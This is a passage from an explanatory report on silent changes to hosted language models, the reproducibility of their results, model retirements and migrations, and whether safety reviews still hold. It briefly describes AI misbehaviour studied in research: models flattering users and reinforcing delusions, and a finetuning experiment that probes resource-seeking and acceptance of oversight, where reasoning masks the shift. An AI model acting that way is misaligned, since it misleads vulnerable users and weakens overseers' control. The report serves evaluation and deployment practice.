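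To track them, the deployer sends short prompts, asks for a single token and records the log probabilities of that token and its main alternatives. Rounding and batching can make these numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the deployer needs to run each prompt several times. It then compares the averages with the baseline and uses shuffling, as before, to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. One token costs very little to generate, so the deployer can run this check often.

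*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which reported the likely undisclosed changes mentioned in the first section, monitored services in this way. The method works only where the provider shares the probabilities, and a shift in them doesn't necessarily change any answer that users see.

If the model has open weights, the deployer can compare the API with a local copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the local copy for each prompt, then ranks the API's answer among them using the local model's probabilities. If both come from the same distribution, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the API's answers keep ranking near one end, the API is running something different. The test needs no earlier baseline, but it is impossible for a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol.

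### Changes that reasoning can hide

A model's tendencies can shift without much effect on its usual answers. Kaplan checked for this by training two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice. The share of subtly harmful advice in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. Kaplan then tested whether the models sought extra resources for themselves, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

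The null test found no difference between two samples of the same model, and the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Llama's answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Qwen, which reasons before answering, behaved as if it had seen only correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. But when Kaplan switched off the reasoning, Qwen's answers also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

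Kaplan therefore recommends testing safety with reasoning on and off. This is useful for a deployer who might later lower the reasoning effort to save money. If reasoning can't be switched off, the lowest available setting is the closest substitute.

The shift also appeared mostly in certain kinds of probe, so a single overall score would not have revealed it. Kaplan deliberately caused all of these changes in small models, and a provider's routine update to a much larger model may have different effects.

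### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, reports a large change under one API name. The researchers tried 14 opening prompts on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through both the API and the chat interface, making 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, wrote the user's messages. Graders looked for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

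They compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results on the same 14 prompts from SpiralBench, an existing test. The model behind gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly ten times as much good as bad in October. The results for chatgpt-4o-latest were roughly the same on both dates, which suggests that the simulated user and the grader didn't cause the difference, since a change in either should have affected both models.

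I'm convinced that the behaviour changed, but the explanation is simpler than the paper suggests. Kirgis and colleagues write that the version remained the same, but gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias that OpenAI can point to a different model, so only the name stayed the same. The result is a good reason not to use such an alias for a deployed assistant, but it isn't evidence that a dated snapshot changed. The exact size of the reversal is also uncertain, because there was only one conversation per prompt and the earlier baseline came from a separate project.

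The same study found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. Probes sent through the API may therefore miss changes in a chat product that an organisation's staff use.

### Did a GPT-4o snapshot change in June 2026?

A stronger claim concerns gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used it to judge pairs of answers. After each judgement, a program adjusted its preference among 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. Liu measured how much training the program on one kind of task changed the preferences it later formed on another, with a score of zero meaning no effect.

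| Batch | Runs | Average score, text to visual tasks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 8 | 1.176 | 0.74 to 1.74 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 0.000 | all zero |

Eight runs per batch are enough to show that the batches differ. If the month made no difference, randomly dividing the 16 scores into two groups of eight would separate them this completely only about once in 6,400 tries. Liu concludes that a silent update is "the only plausible explanation".

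But the runs in each batch shared the same month, software and route to the model, so any of these could have caused the difference. Liu reached the model through a third-party proxy, which could have changed its own settings or sent the requests to another model. On 27 June, Liu called the same snapshot through a different intermediary and the effect returned, averaging 1.254 over five runs. OpenAI could have changed the snapshot and changed it back, but a problem with the first proxy or with Liu's own software is at least as plausible.

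The zeros are themselves suspicious because Liu's program chooses strategies at random and adjusts their weights after every comparison, so two training runs should almost never end with identical weights. If the requests had failed, or the program could not read the replies, the weights might never have changed and every score would have been zero. Liu excludes another GPT-4o result, in which both the preference measure and the accuracy were zero, as a "data artifact".

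Liu could have narrowed down the cause by sending the same requests through both intermediaries and directly to OpenAI on the same day, and by keeping the raw replies. If only one intermediary had produced zeros, OpenAI's snapshot would probably not have been the cause.

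## Can a result from a hosted model be repeated later?

Liu's June runs did not repeat the result of the May ones, but people mean different things by repeating a result. With a hosted model, they may want

- the same output: an identical request gets an identical answer, word for word;
- the same score: the same snapshot gets about the same share of queries right;
- the same conclusion: a later model supports the original finding, for example that one prompt works better than another;
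- the same analysis: someone else marks the saved answers and gets the same result.

The usual precautions help with only some of these aims. In the table, a seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. The last column assumes a closed model that no other host still serves.

| Aim | Temperature of zero | Fixed seed | Pinned snapshot | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | Helps, no guarantee | Helps, no guarantee | Essential, but not enough | Impossible |
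| Same score | Unnecessary, and may change the score | Unnecessary | Usually enough | Impossible |
| Same conclusion | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Fixes only the original model | Possible |
| Same analysis | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Possible with saved answers |

### Why identical requests get different answers

The same request often produces different answers even at a temperature of zero, which switches off random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

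The order of floating-point additions depends on the batch size, and so on how busy the server is. Changing the order has a tiny effect, but it can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

The lab gave an open-weight Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

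LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for serving open models. In one test, 50 runs produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode. A deployer that runs its own model can turn this mode on, but a customer of a hosted API needs the provider to do so.

A fixed seed makes the random draws repeat but doesn't remove the rounding differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output" with its seed setting, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI also returns a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that handled the request. Customers can see from a new fingerprint that the configuration has changed, but they can't request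 the old one.

Rounding can affect scores as well as wording. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues in which batch size, numerical precision, and the type and number of chips changed reasoning models' accuracy at a temperature of zero. Rounding is still unlikely to explain a large gap between two models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was similar across models. It was significant for tokens with a probability between 20% and 80%, and negligible for nearly certain or nearly impossible ones.

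### Repeating a score

Most deployers don't need identical wording. Suppose model A always gets 400 of the 500 medicines queries right, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 60 right. It will average 430, and 95% of the time two runs will differ by no more than about 11 answers. If the first run scores 430, a second run of 421 is consistent with it, but a second run of 400 is not.

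Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published scores. They began with 85 papers from two software conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with usable code and data, but the team could run only five. They repeated most of these experiments 30 times. Two papers' results repeated in part, and the other three papers' results did not repeat.

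The largest gaps were in a study of translating programs between programming languages. It reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully. In 15 new runs, the 95% interval for the success rate was 45.6% to 55.3%. But the original paper did not specify the GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either could explain the drop, so the result doesn't show that a fixed snapshot got worse.

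Most of the 85 papers failed for simpler reasons. Thirty-five supplied no code or data, 15 supplied too little to use, and eight did not name the model. Retired models caused problems in at least four of the 18 more promising studies. Model retirement was the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and the team could do nothing about it.

### Repeating a conclusion

A finding can fail on a later model even if the original experiment was sound. In another of the five studies, Ahmed and colleagues added automatically extracted facts about a program to the prompt to help the model summarise the code. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test on a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5, the extra facts still helped slightly with Java but made the Python and PHP summaries worse. Deployers should therefore test a prompting technique that worked in a study on their own model before relying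 on it.

A conclusion sometimes holds even when the scores change. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study of generating regular expressions (patterns for searching text), they reproduced only five of 26 scores but saw the same trends. Their example of a trend is that the model succeeded more often with ten attempts than with one, which isn't very reassuring because it would be true of almost any model.

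### One name for several models

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and combined some of the results on screening and diagnosis. GPT-4's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition that it identified, averaged 83% across four studies. GPT-3.5's averaged 70%.

In an October letter, *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected that "GPT-4" had referred to several snapshots over the review period, so the 83% described no single system that a clinician could use. Zhang added that the review had recorded only the name and type of each model, not the testing dates. Zhang asked the team to report versions and dates, check whether studies with no stated version affected the results, and say in the abstract that they had not formally tested the differences between models.

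Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, answered that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical and that the figure is an average over closely related models. They had recorded versions and dates in an appendix and wrote "not explicitly reported" where a study gave no date. They agreed that GPT-4's higher sensitivity was not evidence that it was better than GPT-3.5.

Zhang is right that the average does not describe any particular snapshot, a point accepted in the reply. But the letter does not show that differences between snapshots caused the variation in results. Its main evidence is the fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 84% to 51%. That fall came largely from a new tendency to call numbers composite, so it is weak evidence about diagnosing depression. The studies also differed in the conditions they covered, their data sources and their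 standards for a correct diagnosis.

The reply corrects Zhang about what the team recorded. Zhang's misunderstanding was reasonable, because the review's main text mentions only the model's name, its type and the prompting approach. Johnson and colleagues did not report the extra check that Zhang requested, but with only four studies, it could hardly have settled the matter.

The review's 83% figure for GPT-4's sensitivity is useless as a forecast for a clinic choosing a model, whatever caused the spread in results. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which you would expect a new study's result to fall, runs from 2% to 100%.

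### What researchers should report

Better records in the original studies would have prevented much of this dispute. Zhang points out that TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies, requires the model's name, version and snapshot date. The CHART Collaborative's checklist, published in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), requires the name, the version and the date of release or last update. Its accompanying diagram has spaces for the query dates, the number of repeat queries and any discrepancies.

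For software engineering, Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report the exact version, the date of the study and every setting they configured. They also recommend reporting default settings, because a provider may change them. They recommend publishing the full prompts and answers where privacy allows, but require this only for some studies of how people use commercial tools.

Few researchers have met these standards. In an earlier review of 137 chatbot studies, the CHART team found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology papers and compared those published before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared on 25 July 2024.

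| Detail reported | Before (124 papers) | After (122 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 100% | 100% |
| Exact version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 13.7% | 19.4% |

Only the fall in full prompts was statistically significant. The comparison is a weak test of whether the checklist works, because it ends in December 2024 and many of the later papers probably report experiments finished before the checklist came out.

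Authors can also limit their claims, since few tests of public chatbots could show that performance is repeatable. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* describes its results as answers from a five-day period that do not establish "repeatable performance".

### Saving the answers or keeping the model

If the medicines team found after model A's retirement that 20 of the reference answers were out of date, it could fix them and rescore the model's saved answers without querying the model again. The archive should include the full prompts, the retrieved passages and all the marks. If the grader was also a hosted model, its provider may have withdrawn it too.

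This takes little storage. At 3,400 tokens per query, the prompts and answers for 500 queries come to 1.7 million tokens, or a few megabytes of text. The main difficulty is privacy, since real questions about medicines may contain personal details that the team must remove before sharing the archive.

Saved answers don't show how a model would respond to new questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had to query the March version of GPT-4 to discover that it called most composite numbers prime too, because the saved answers from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's test covered only 500 prime numbers.

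Open weights solve that problem, because anyone who keeps a copy can rescore the old answers and ask new questions years later. To identify the copy, Baltes and colleagues suggest reporting its checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. Renting an open-weight model from a host is less dependable, because the host can change how it runs the model. Even with a private copy, getting the same answers word for word requires batch-independent software. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different chip or software version may still change the numbers.

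The disadvantages are that someone has to host the model and that its quality is often lower than that of the best closed models. Someone who only wants to repeat a test can rent a suitable computer for a few hours. A deployer that runs its assistant on the model needs the computer all month, which is expensive for an assistant with as little traffic as the medicines assistant.

Open-weight models are still uncommon in some fields. *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training* (Silacci, Giachetti and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of such assistants, only two of which used open-weight models.

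Baltes and colleagues recommend testing an open model alongside the closed one. If a later team reproduces the original score with the open model but not with the closed one, the team's queries and marking are probably sound, and the closed model or its service has probably changed. Once the provider retires the closed model, the team can repeat only the open model's test.

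## What happens when a provider retires a model and names a successor?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic retired claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, the snapshot used as an example in the first section. The undated alias claude-sonnet-4-5 stopped working the same day. Deployers had 61 days' notice and a recommended replacement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but they could not keep using the old model on Anthropic's own API.

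### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for image models and specialised variants. Models with "preview" in the name may get only two weeks' notice, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can switch models quickly. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

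OpenAI sometimes gives less than six months' notice before retiring a model. GPT-5 gets six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October, the company gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and the last two dated snapshots of GPT-4o. Its list of retirements includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled a much larger shutdown for 23 October. It included the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed all of these from its table of upcoming shutdowns, so the shutdown almost certainly went ahead, although the missing entries do not directly confirm it.

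Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and has recently given little more. Claude Opus 4.5 has exactly 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, which for recent models is a year after release. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, although its date had passed on 15 October.

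Google can retire preview models with even less notice. It announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days before shutting it down. Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable model one month before retirement, and later requests typically return an error.

The date also depends on where the deployer gets the model. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but remains on OpenAI's API until January 2027. On Microsoft's Azure, standard deployments were due to stop on 31 March 2026, according to a support-forum answer to Hardip Patel (2026). Providers can also change the date. Google Cloud postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by five months, 18 days before it was due, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

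### When the old name keeps working

Google now often redirects requests for an old model instead of rejecting them. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated gemini-3.5-flash, the first section's example of a stable name whose model "usually" doesn't change, and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. That day, it also redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's changelog contains no earlier warning of either change.

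The Gemini 2.5 models had slightly more notice. On 18 September, Google wrote that they were "not deprecated" and would remain available "until further notice". Google gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash and been charged at Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices.

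Redirection doesn't guarantee that the assistant will keep working. Gemini 3.8 Flash uses a different setting for reasoning, has no sampling settings such as temperature, and checks calls to outside tools differently. An old request may fail, or it may succeed on a model the deployer has never tested. An untested answer may be better than an error for an assistant that recommends films, but an error is safer for the medicines assistant because users and staff can see that something is wrong.

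### What "recommended replacement" means

A recommended replacement is the model the provider suggests its customers move to. The provider does not promise that this model will cost the same, behave the same way or suit the same task. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, response times and costs before switching.

The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In June 2026, OpenAI named GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, according to a reply to the developer forum question *Clarification needed*. By August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November GPT-6.1 Sol. A deployer who had tested GPT-5.5 could still move to it, since OpenAI had not announced its retirement.

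Anthropic changes its recommended replacements even after retiring a model. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June, Make told customers to move to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's table now lists the replacement as Sonnet 5.5, which came out more than three months after Sonnet 4 was retired.

The price can also be very different. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to replace the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and in late August it was selling Sol for $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. For the two later snapshots, it recommends GPT-6 Luna, which costs a fortieth as much per token. For GPT-4.1, GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) directs users of the Copilot programming assistant to GPT-5.5, while OpenAI directs its API customers to GPT-6 Luna, which did not exist when GitHub made its change in June.

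Customers who let Google redirect them from Gemini 2.5 Pro move to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its price per token will double when the introductory price ends on 31 December 2026, tbreak reports. From 15 December, Google will also redirect Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. The two cost the same per token, but Google warns that Carbon may use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks.

A recommended replacement can be unsuitable even if it answers well. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a family wellness app whose data must stay in Canada, but the recommended models seemed to offer only American, European or global processing. The deployer should therefore test a named successor in the same way as any other candidate. Some retired models have no named successor, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 video models.

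### When developers actually move

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) measured how developers respond to retirements by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a program, each with a short message describing it). Kim combined the names of retired models with terms such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "model_not_found", and collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026.

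Software matched the messages to official retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It kept 5,139 commits that seemed to move away from a retiring model, including 3,933 about models that had already been shut down. Two coders independently checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. The rest included updates to lists of models and commits that moved to the retired model instead of away from it.

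These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so Kim reweighted the results. The estimated share of migrations made after shutdown rose from 72% to 82% (95% interval 79% to 84%). The median commit in the timing data came 39 days after shutdown.

The 82% probably includes many applications that had not broken. Kim's abstract describes the late migrations as coming "after the application had started failing", but the coders judged only 40% of the genuine post-shutdown migrations to be repairs to a live product. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. If those shares apply to the whole collection, about a third of genuine migrations were repairs made after shutdown.

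The search method may also have over-represented late migrations. A developer who moves early might write only "upgrade to Sonnet 4.6", which the search would miss, while one fixing a failure is likely to mention the old model or copy the error message. The study covers only public code, so it provides little evidence about companies with private code and a planned process, such as Verint.

### Does longer notice help?

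Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models happened after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. In Kim's model of individual commits, 2.7 times as much notice is associated with about three-quarters lower odds of migrating late. The pattern is less consistent across individual retirements.

| Retired product | Provider | Notice (days) | Migrations after shutdown |
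|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |

Kim reports a correlation of −0.53 between length of notice and late migration across 13 retirements (p = 0.06). The longest notice was for the Assistants API, which was a service for building assistants rather than a model. Leaving it meant rewriting code, which gave developers another reason to plan ahead. Without it, the correlation is only about −0.3 among the 11 models in the paper's table with a known notice period.

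All of Anthropic's retirements in the table had shorter notice than any of OpenAI's, so differences between the two companies' customers could also explain part of the gap. Longer notice probably helps because it gives developers more time, but these data can't show how much.

Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Migrations stayed at roughly 23 to 29 a week from February through July, with no rise before either date or after the shutdown. By contrast, in the week after each of three Claude shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week beforehand. Kim could not tell whether Google had shut the model down gradually or the projects depended on it less.

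### What broke and what developers changed

Some applications stopped with a "not found" error. Others, in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), failed silently because the program caught the error and displayed something else, such as an apology, an empty result or a demonstration answer. One breed-identification tool answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A deployer's monitoring should therefore check both that the application is running and that the model is still answering.

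Changing the model's name did not always fix the problem, because some replacements rejected the old setting for maximum answer length or any temperature other than the default. About 7.5% of commit messages mention changes to settings like these. More deployers will have this problem because Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects temperature settings for every model.

The code changes were usually small, with a median of 14 added lines in two files. Applications that only sent prompts needed six added lines, and those that retrieved documents needed 155. Applications with a fine-tuned model, which the developer had trained further on its own examples, needed 693 because that training doesn't carry over to the replacement.

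Kim found the model's name written directly into the source code in 94% of migrations. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression test, although 11% of the changes added some kind of check. Many developers apparently switched models without measuring what else the switch affected.

Projects that already had a common software layer for calling several providers migrated late almost as often as projects without one (70% of the time, compared with 72%). Kim writes that the layer made the fix smaller, but the paper reports a median of 20 added lines with a layer and eight without. The projects with a layer may simply have been larger.

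Among migrations with a named destination, only 8% changed provider, and another 16% added a second provider. Kim concludes that a provider would lose few customers by giving longer notice. The low rate doesn't mean developers were satisfied, since moving to another company usually takes more work than changing a model name.

### Pinning a snapshot or following an alias

A deployer who pins a snapshot (requests it by its fixed identifier) keeps the same model, but has to switch to another by the snapshot's retirement date. Aliases such as chat-latest and gemini-flash-latest can keep working after a model is retired, but the provider may point them to a new model before the deployer has tested it.

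Some aliases change in behaviour and are also retired. The behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest changed a lot between August and October 2025, and the alias shut down completely on 23 July 2026. OpenAI will also shut down the plain gpt-5 alias on the same day as GPT-5's dated snapshot, so switching to the undated name would not keep an assistant running any longer.

Pinning is still the better choice for the medicines assistant, because a known end date is easier to plan for than an unannounced change. Coders found a failure attributed to a pinned snapshot in only six of 118 genuine migrations. But the deployer needs a reliable reminder, such as a program that checks the model's shutdown date through OpenAI's API every day. Emails are less reliable because, as Kim points out, they may go to a contractor who set up the account.

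The notice period may also be much longer than the time available for testing the recommended replacement. In the table, the overlap is the number of days both models are available before the provider shuts down the old one or redirects its requests.

| Old model | Recommended replacement | Notice (days) | Overlap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 183 | 73 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-6.1 Terra | 183 | 46 |
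| GPT-4.1 | GPT-6 Luna | 92 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 36 |

46 days would have been too short for Tursio's first migration, which took a couple of months, but long enough for its later two-week routine. A deployer can also gain time by testing new models as they appear instead of waiting for a retirement notice. For GPT-4.1, that would have added about three weeks.

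### Moving users in stages

Once a candidate has passed the tests, a staged rollout limits the damage from any problems they missed. The deployer might send 5% of users to the new model for a week, then 25%, then everyone. It is better to assign models by user than by query, so that nobody gets two models in the same conversation.

For the medicines assistant, 5% of a week's traffic is about 1,170 queries. If the new model returns an unreadable answer once in 1,000 queries, there is a 69% chance that at least one will appear in the first week. Rarer faults will probably take longer to appear. The deployer should decide in advance which results will stop the rollout, as it did for the earlier tests.

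*All AI updates*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends keeping the model's name in a configuration file. The deployer can then switch back to the old model without editing the program. The deployer also has to restore the old prompt, settings and parser, because the new versions may not work with the old model.

Switching back is possible only until the provider retires the old model. For Claude Opus 4.5, a deployer who wanted to be able to switch back for four weeks would have to move its last users by 25 December 2026, only 32 days after the announcement. After retirement, the deployer needs another tested model to fall back on. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model available, but customers must negotiate this with its sales team.

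Deployers should keep the test set in their own files. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals platform and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them had to move their tests and prompts as well as their models.

### Losing GPT-4o

ChatGPT's users had much less control over the timing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote that losing the model "without warning" could be unpleasant for people who relied on it for advice about their lives. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026).

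On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is a poor measure of how much people valued the model, because users had to select it themselves and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people.

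OpenAI said some users wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Higher scores in mathematics or medicine could not replace those qualities. OpenAI said it had used this feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to offer more control over tone. That did not satisfy #keep4o (2026), a campaign by users and developers, which called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust".

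Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show that it was better for them. OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and the April 2025 update showed how easily friendliness could become flattery. But a deployer who tests only accuracy can miss something its users value. Asking a few regular users to try the candidate model would help, provided someone also checks whether the answers they like are sound.

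### Preserving retired weights

Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that users have to migrate, that researchers lose access to models they are studying, and that retirement creates risks for safety and for the models' welfare, if they have any. The company has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again.

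If Anthropic makes retired Claude models available again, researchers could ask them new questions, which they can't do with saved answers. But the company has given no date, and preserving a model's weights doesn't keep it available to a deployed assistant. A deployer still using Claude Opus 4.5 has to switch models by 22 January 2027 or find another platform that continues to offer it.

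## Does a safety review still hold after the model changes?

A deployer that replaces Claude Opus 4.5 before 22 January 2027 will still have a safety review, but the review will describe the old model. A safety review is the evidence a deployer used to decide that its assistant was safe enough to launch. It usually combines the deployer's own tests with the provider's system card, a published report on how the provider tested the model and what it found.

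### What a review assumes

The reasoning behind a review is short:

1. The reviewers tested system S and found it acceptable.
2. Users now get their answers from S.
3. So the findings apply to the answers users get.

S has to mean the whole assistant, because users never meet the model alone. Each kind of change damages the argument differently.

| Change | Effect on the review |
|---|---|
| New weights, from a successor or a moved alias | No finding about the model carries over without a new test |
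| New serving software or numerical precision | The weights are still the tested ones, but some answers may differ |
| New routing | The findings cover only requests that still reach the tested model |
| New safety filter | Findings about harmful answers and wrongly blocked questions are both out of date |
| New system prompt or documents | The deployer has changed S itself |
| New users or a new purpose | S is the same, but the reviewers tested it on different questions |

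The last row is easy to miss because nothing technical has changed. Suppose reviewers tested the medicines assistant with pharmacists' questions, such as what the maximum dose is, and the organisation then opens it to the public. A member of the public may ask what to do after taking too much, which the reviewers may not have tested.

A model that keeps learning from its users would be even harder to review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that training and deployment then become one continuous process. Step 2 would fail soon after every review, even if the provider never released a new version.

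### Linking a published evaluation to the system in use

A chain of custody is a checkable link from a published evaluation to the exact system the provider now serves. The term comes from criminal evidence, where a written record shows who held an item between the crime scene and the court.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for such a link at nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions on topics such as version names, retirement and safety testing. It has four separate questions for seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, but the answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals.

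| What the provider makes public | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| API model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Identifiers that it documents as fixed | 5 |
| An evaluation that names the fixed identifier it tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

Most providers publish safety results, but customers can't tell exactly which model the results describe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not link either name to a dated snapshot, such as the gpt-5-2025-08-07 offered in the API.

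Anthropic is the only provider that specifies which version it tested. It states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not all the results describe the model that customers use.

The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading. Under one definition in the study, an outsider only has to be able to match an API response to the right evaluation using public information. Anthropic arguably meets that definition, since the API returns a fixed name and the card covers the model of that name. Abraham and Bucknall score it zero because the name is only the provider's claim, and nobody outside can check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the ones that were tested. A deployer that trusts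 the provider can work with a match it can't verify, but for most of the nine providers it has no match at all.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers separately, so the study doesn't measure how often two raters would agree. That makes small gaps in the ranking unreliable. The zero is more reliable, because the team tried to disprove it by searching the documentation for counterexamples. But it still describes only what providers publish, and a provider may have perfect internal records.

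*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covered 13 companies (seven developers and six hosts). None had public documentation of the full chain from the model tested to the model served, which would include a versioned record of what the company tested, an identifier for what it now serves, and an account of which changes lead it to run new tests or narrow its earlier safety claims.

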